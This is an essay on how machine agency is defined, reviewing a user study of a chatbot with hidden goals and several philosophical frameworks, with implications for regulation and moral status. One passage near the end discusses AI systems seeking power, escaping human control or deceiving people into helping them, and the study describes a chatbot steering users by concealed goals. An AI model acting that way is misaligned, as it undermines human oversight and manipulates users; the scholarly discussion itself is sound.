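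In 40-minute interviews, participants first went through their own conversations, then saw extracts from other people's. Finally, the researchers showed them Day's strategy, its goals and the psychological profile it had kept of them. Two researchers coded the 22 transcripts for four aspects of agency: intention, execution (carrying an intention out), adaptation and delimitation (setting limits). They attributed each instance to the human, the AI or both, and a remark could receive several codes.

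| Located in | Intention | Execution | Adaptation | Delimitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human | Wanting to choose the topic | Ending the chat when bored | Starting to use exclamation marks because Day did | Objecting when an AI claims to have made coffee |
| The AI | Seeming to try to impress the participant | "Railroading" the conversation | Matching the participant's energy | Making a participant feel she had hurt its feelings |
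| Both | Day asks about a subject the participant could discuss for years | Day talks "some sense" into a participant | Day becomes more critical after a participant asks it to | A participant tells an AI things she would never tell a person |

Half the participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, and 16 noticed it adjusting to them. Twelve acted on its suggestions, including a man who took his girlfriend to a bookstore. When Day refused a request, participants tended to think it was setting its own limits, although Yun and colleagues couldn't tell whether the refusals came from the underlying model's safety training.

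Seeing the hidden goals changed how all 22 participants understood their conversations. One had thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but that version of Day never went deep with anyone. Participants still described Day as having "wanted" depth or "decided" to move on, and 16 still credited it with adapting to them.

Yun and colleagues conclude that the participants and Day created agency together, turn by turn. Their evidence supports this as a description of how control of a conversation felt. It gives weaker support to a claim about where agency was, because the coders looked for words such as "want" and "decide", and people also say that a satnav "wants" them to turn left. The grid already had a row for agency located in both. The coders settled disagreements by discussion and did not report how often they had agreed. The sample was small, and Day's instructions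 gave it the goals and boredom that participants then noticed.

The participants' attitudes to Day also varied more than Day itself did. One called it "its own entity" and was happy to let it lead, while another compared it to a calculator. If recognition alone made something an agent, Day would have been an agent in one conversation and a tool in the other, even though much the same software ran in both.

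Participants' actions are more revealing than the verbs they used. One stopped teasing Day because he felt guilty, but feeling guilty towards Day means treating it as a moral patient, not necessarily as an agent. Another came closer to the recognition that Brandom describes by holding Day responsible for what it asserted. She objected that Day was "lying" when it told her it had eaten lunch, and that it should have admitted it wasn't human.

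## Competing answers on which attributes define agency in machines

When a participant accused the chatbot Day of lying, she assumed that it could lie. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that no current AI system can lie, because a liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it, whereas an AI system's design and data determine its output. Rehak would therefore direct the complaint to the organisation that runs Day. Other writers would call Day a limited agent, or an agent to the extent that people treated it as one.

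These writers define agency in machines by different attributes. Most of them give one of five answers:

- A machine is an agent if it meets certain minimum requirements, and it can then be more or less of one.
- Agency is a profile of levels on several attributes.
- An agent must have intentions of its own.
- An agent must help to keep itself in existence.
- Agency depends on how people treat a thing, or belongs to a whole network of people and things.

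### Minimum requirements with degrees above them

Bent thinks the word "agent" is now used too broadly. Two papers at one AI conference were both about "agents", but in one, several language models worked together on medical decisions, and in the other, programs learned tasks such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. A test designed for the medical system would be little use for evaluating the other programs, so a claim that "agents" have improved is very ambiguous.

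Bent therefore sets three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent then rates a system that qualifies as threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interacting with its environment and pursuing goals, because it has simple sensors and one job. It is intermediate for temporal coherence, because it stores a map, and for autonomy, because it returns to its charger without help. It is weakest at learning, because it never gets better at cleaning. The simulated characters of the generative agents project are at least intermediate on all five dimensions.

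Lassiter and Bent have collected tests for each dimension. One of them scores how well a robot finds its way around. A failed trip scores 0, and a successful one scores

length of the shortest route ÷ length of the route taken.

A robot that travels 12 metres to reach a kitchen 9 metres away scores 0.75. Another test gives an agent 1 point for choosing the best tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better one and −1 for misusing one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that chose the best tool seven times out of ten, ignored a better one twice and misused one once would score 0.5.

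Both tests measure skill rather than autonomy. Lassiter and Bent report an argument that developers can set the two independently, so a very capable agent might still have to ask its user to approve every step. One of the scales they include therefore bases the level of autonomy on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch.

A minimum set of requirements gives a yes-or-no answer, which researchers need when they decide which systems to compare, but it is hard to apply consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems, which give advice by following fixed rules, partly because they can't learn. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, though, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent without it. Bent could still exclude these systems without that reason, because they only give advice and don't act on their environment.

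Bent also considers the objection that a strict definition would discourage unusual research. Bent replies that the word is already used so broadly that it hinders scientific discussion, and that the graded dimensions keep the framework flexible. To the objection that new terminology is hard to impose, Bent answers that researchers can adopt the framework as it proves useful. This appeal to usefulness is reasonable for a technical vocabulary. It would be a weaker defence of a theory of what agency is, which Bent doesn't offer.

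### Profiles of agency

Dung describes an agent by its level on five dimensions, each of which covers a wide range:

| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks some states and avoids others, as bacteria do | Chooses actions by working out the value of their outcomes |
| Autonomy | Starts acting without a prompt | Relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in |
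| Efficacy | Acts on a real or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned to do things for what they make possible later | Carries out coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs that it can combine with different goals, though these may not be enough for acting for reasons | Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

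Dung keeps one requirement, a minimal degree of goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random could start by itself and knock over a lamp, but it wouldn't be an agent because it wouldn't be pursuing anything. Dung says one system has more agency than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimensions, each is more of an agent only in those respects.

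In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions with levels from 0 to 5, and apply them to four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

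Newer models have since replaced both language models, but the profiles show how the method works. AlphaGo has little efficacy despite its skill, because it affects only a game of Go. The Waymo car has far more efficacy than ChatGPT-3.5 because it moves through real traffic, but less generality because it only drives. By Dung's rule, only three of the six pairs have a clear order. Claude has more agency than either AlphaGo or ChatGPT-3.5, and the car has more than AlphaGo.

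The two frameworks differ on whether a chatbot without tools has efficacy. Dung counts only effects that a system has without anyone's help, so the chatbot has no efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count effects through other people, and give ChatGPT-3.5 a 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what users decide.

Dung's 2024 verdict applies to language models "when not augmented in some way". It doesn't apply to a coding agent that edits files and runs programs, which clearly has efficacy in a digital environment. Dung also pointed out that a chatbot has little capacity to plan long-term if it can't carry knowledge between conversations. An agent that keeps notes and works from them has overcome at least part of that limitation.

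Chai and Railton also prefer profiles to a single definition. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, learning, planning and autonomy, and reserve memory of past events, communication and emotion for more sophisticated agents. A sponge larva has a low agency profile, but it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. A grain of sand might follow the same path through the water, but it would not be an agent because the current would be carrying it.

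Profiles can show how a cat differs from a chess program, which the word "agent" can't do if it applies to every animal and most AI systems. Their weak point is the choice of dimensions. Dung includes acting for reasons and leaves out generality, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality and do not require humanlike mental states. A surgeon who can't cook is no less of an agent than one who can, so generality looks more like a measure of usefulness or risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can reply that their framework is for governing AI and that a general system can cause trouble in more places, but that is a good reason to measure generality, not to treat it as part of agency.

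### Intentions of one's own

Rehak argues that no combination of attributes would make current AI systems agents, because agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting differently, a conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* reports that philosophers similarly deny agency to artificial systems that can't deliberate about goals they have set themselves.

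Rehak's best argument is that a machine's purposes come from people. A delivery robot takes a parcel to number 12 because a company wants it there. If the robot keeps going to number 14, the company fixes it like any other tool. If it behaves unpredictably, that is because its developers included some randomness or made a mistake. Calling the robot an agent can distract people from the company that chose to use it.

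This standard seems too high for agency in general. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* objects that accounts modelled on human agency exclude most animals as well as machines. A crow that drops a nut on a road to crack it is acting, whether or not it consciously decides to, even though nobody holds it responsible for what it does.

Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representations is also doubtful. Researchers have found emotion directions inside language models, and these are evidence that a model represents something, whether or not they involve consciousness.

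A defender of Rehak could accept that crows have a simpler kind of agency, and require conscious intentions only for the kind that carries responsibility. This would keep the practical point about companies, but it would also make the view an account of moral agency and leave open whether machines have the simpler kind.

One of the tests that Lassiter and Bent collected scores AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Its designers took these ideas from American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A coding agent that kept to its task despite distractions and anticipated the side effects of a change would score well. Rehak could reply that the test only measures whether a system behaves as if it had intentions. Whether the system consciously decides anything would remain in dispute, because a test of behaviour can't settle that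 question.

### Keeping oneself in existence

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, do not require consciousness. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system itself creates the distinction between itself and its surroundings.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. A gliding bird meets this condition, although the wind carries it, because it uses small wing movements to steer.
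- Normativity: the system regulates its activity according to norms, so that what it does can succeed or fail.

An agent's activity must also help to sustain it. A bacterium meets the three conditions through its metabolism, but an artificial system could also qualify if it produced and maintained itself in the right way. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is "not restricted to living organisms", and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the conditions don't include being alive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces such organisation from the simplest self-maintaining cells to human autonomy.

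The main argument concerns individuality. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think a robot's status as an agent similarly depends on its designer or an observer. But the observer is also an individual. If the observer's individuality depended on a second observer, and the second's on a third, the explanation would never end. They conclude that an agent must define itself.

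The regress shows that some individuals must define themselves, but not that every agent must. A robot's designers could set its boundaries, and the robot could still act within them. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that an observer could have drawn those boundaries elsewhere, perhaps around the robot and its charging station, so nothing makes any one boundary the robot's own. This is a difference between robots and cells, but it would rule out robots as agents only if an agent's boundaries had to be independent of observers.

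Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the conditions to language models and describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks". They argue that a model fails the individuality condition because its activity does not produce the model or even directly affect it. It fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and it only partly meets the asymmetry condition.

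They still think language models are important, and argue that people who dismiss them as simple statistical machines overlook real dangers and benefits. A person and a model together can also produce a new form of agency, in which the technology comes closer to forming intentions than earlier tools did. For example, someone who writes half a sentence and accepts the model's ending may form an opinion she didn't have when she started.

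### Attribution and networks

Some writers locate agency outside the individual system. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or only something that people ascribe. The ascription view and Bruno Latour's view both move attention away from what is inside a machine, but they differ because Latour's speed bump slows drivers down whether or not anyone thinks of it as an agent.

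The network view suits work that no participant does alone. When a coding agent fixes a fault, the user chooses the task, the model proposes a change, a testing program rejects the first attempt, and a colleague's old comment reveals the cause. Crediting the model with the whole repair would be misleading. But someone who wants to prevent the next fault has to know what each participant contributed, and she can't learn that from calling them all agents. A defender of Latour can reply that researchers who adopt the view should trace exactly these contributions. If so, the view is a good method for studying how things happen, but researchers still need other terms to distinguish the user's choice from the old comment.

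The view that agency is something people attribute has some support, because attributing it changes behaviour. People expect things from an agent that they don't expect from other objects. But Dung points out that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly influence people's judgements about machines. If agency were only attribution, a friendlier face could make a robot more of an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros also reject the idea that social convention can settle what AI systems are.

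The regress argument is more convincing here than it was against robots. Attributing agency is something people do, so if nobody were an agent until someone else had attributed agency to them, nobody could make the first attribution. This problem doesn't arise for a more modest version of the view that attribution creates agency, in which attribution gives agents only a social standing, such as the power to make a binding contract.

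### Five cases compared

A corporation and a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving her eyes, are useful comparisons because neither is an AI system. The AI agent in the table takes instructions in the morning, then writes and tests software until evening. None of these writers considers all five cases, so many of the verdicts are inferences from their definitions. Bent's requirements are meant only for AI.

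| Case | Minimum requirements (Bent) | Profile (Dung) | Intentions of its own (Rehak) | Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Attribution, or a network (Latour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, because it doesn't plan | Borderline, with one simple goal at most | No | No | Attribution: rarely. Network: yes |
| Chatbot without tools | No, because it has no lasting effect on its environment | Yes, but without efficacy | No | No | Attribution: depends on the user. Network: yes |
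| AI agent working for a day on software | Yes | Yes, with planning and efficacy but doubtful intentionality | No | No | Attribution: often. Network: yes |
| Corporation | Yes, if its staff are part of it | Yes, if its staff are part of it | Unclear, because it has no consciousness apart from its members' | Possibly | Attribution: yes, in law. Network: yes |
| Person with locked-in syndrome | Unclear, because she affects most things through other people | Yes, but without efficacy | Yes | Yes | Attribution: only if others notice. Network: yes |

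Giving the chatbot tools makes it an agent only under Bent's requirements, because the tools let it change files and the work requires it to plan and keep track of what it has done. For Dung, the tools raise the system's levels on several dimensions. For Rehak and for Barandiaran and colleagues, neither adding tools nor having a coding agent work for a month instead of a day makes the system an agent, because it still works towards a goal that someone else set and does nothing to keep itself in existence.

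The person with locked-in syndrome is clearly an agent, so a lack of efficacy can't be what disqualifies the chatbot without tools. Rehak would say that she has intentions, unlike the chatbot, and Barandiaran and colleagues would say that her body maintains itself, even if she depends on carers. Dung would say that she ranks much higher on other dimensions, such as acting for reasons.

Her case also counts against the view that agency depends on others attributing it. If her doctors think she is unconscious and her sister then notices her blinking in answer to questions, the sister has discovered an agent who was already there.

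The verdicts on the corporation depend on whether its employees count as parts of it. If they do, it has a great deal of efficacy, but if they are outsiders it has none, because it can't even post a letter without their help. Rehak says that organisations have interests and may know the truth, but a corporation has no conscious experience apart from that of its members. Rehak can answer that the members make its conscious decisions, whereas an AI system has no conscious members. This is plausible, but it means that an organisation can get its intentions from its parts. Rehak would then need to explain why an AI agent can't get its intentions from the people who direct it.

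A corporation could count as an agent under the self-maintenance approach, because it pays its staff, replaces those who leave and earns the money to continue. Tomczyk argues that this approach, unlike one based on intentions, can show that systems containing people are autonomous agents without being human themselves. A corporation might therefore be an agent while the software that does much of its work is not.

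### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

One way to separate the two kinds of dispute is to ask whether people would still disagree if they knew everything about how a system works. Bent and Barandiaran could agree about which files a coding agent changed, how it planned the work and who pays for its electricity. If they still disagreed about whether it was an agent, they would be using the word differently. The disagreement over ChatGPT-3.5's efficacy is also about how to use a word, since Dung agrees with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that the system affects the world only through people.

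Other disagreements are about facts that don't depend on how anyone defines agency, such as whether a language model represents its situation, keeps a goal despite distractions, or has any conscious experience. Researchers can already test the first two, though they have no agreed test for the third.

Some disputes about the word "agent" also involve predictions. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that minds arose through the evolution of agency, so calling a language model an agent implies that it is on the way to having a mind. If systems that do nothing to maintain themselves developed minds, the case for tying agency to self-maintenance would be weaker. Some definitions can therefore be better than others, even though people are free to use the word differently.

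Dung allows for two interpretations of the profile, and the case for it doesn't depend on which is correct. On the metaphysical interpretation, agency has a nature of its own, and a profile that explains a lot is more likely to describe it correctly. On the pragmatic one, the profile only has to be useful, and there may be no further fact for it to describe. Dung's case does assume that artificial agents are conceptually possible, because an account that ruled them out couldn't describe how AI systems differ. Someone who thinks agency requires intentions no machine could have would reject that assumption, and the profile's usefulness wouldn't prove them wrong.

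### What regulation and moral status depend on

A law that applied only to "agents" would cover different things depending on the definition. Bent's requirements would exclude a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, while Latour's view would include speed bumps. Bent notes that people working on public policy have already cited one advocacy group's definition, and worries that laws could rest on incomplete or outdated definitions.

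Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by regulating particular attributes. A rule about software that can transfer money without approval, for example, would apply whether or not anyone called the software an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest matching each dimension to a different kind of rule. More autonomy calls for closer monitoring and a way to intervene, and more efficacy calls for stronger safety measures. Complex goals make it harder to check whether a system is doing what people want, and generality affects whether rules for a single industry are enough. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also see a case for regularly reassessing a system in the setting where people use it, because new tools can change its profile. None of these measures requires shifting responsibility away from companies, which is Rehak's main worry.

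Profiles also help to identify more serious dangers. Dung thinks that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect the risk that a highly capable AI system will seek power and escape human control. If a system depends on people to carry out its plans, they can stop helping once they notice a problem. This safeguard is weaker for an agent that can carry out the plans itself. But Dung points out that low efficacy doesn't remove the danger, because a system could deceive people into helping it, or people could use it to harm others.

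Different attributes matter for moral status. Most philosophers think a being matters morally for its own sake if it is sentient. Some also think a kind of agency could be enough without consciousness. Dung explains what this second view would need, without taking a side. A system with no goals has no interests based on agency. Simple goals aren't enough, because they don't show that the outcome matters to the system. Ending a system's existence could be worse if it has long-term plans, since they would be left unfinished. The best candidate for a kind of agency that is enough for moral status may be the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them.

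The corporation is a difficult case for the view that agency alone is enough. It pursues goals, plans decades ahead and reviews its own priorities, but few people think that closing it down wrongs the corporation itself rather than its staff and customers. Supporters of the view could reply that only the corporation's members reflect, so it doesn't endorse its interests in the required sense. They would then have to say what kind of reflection an AI system would need, and why a written review of its own goals would or wouldn't be enough.
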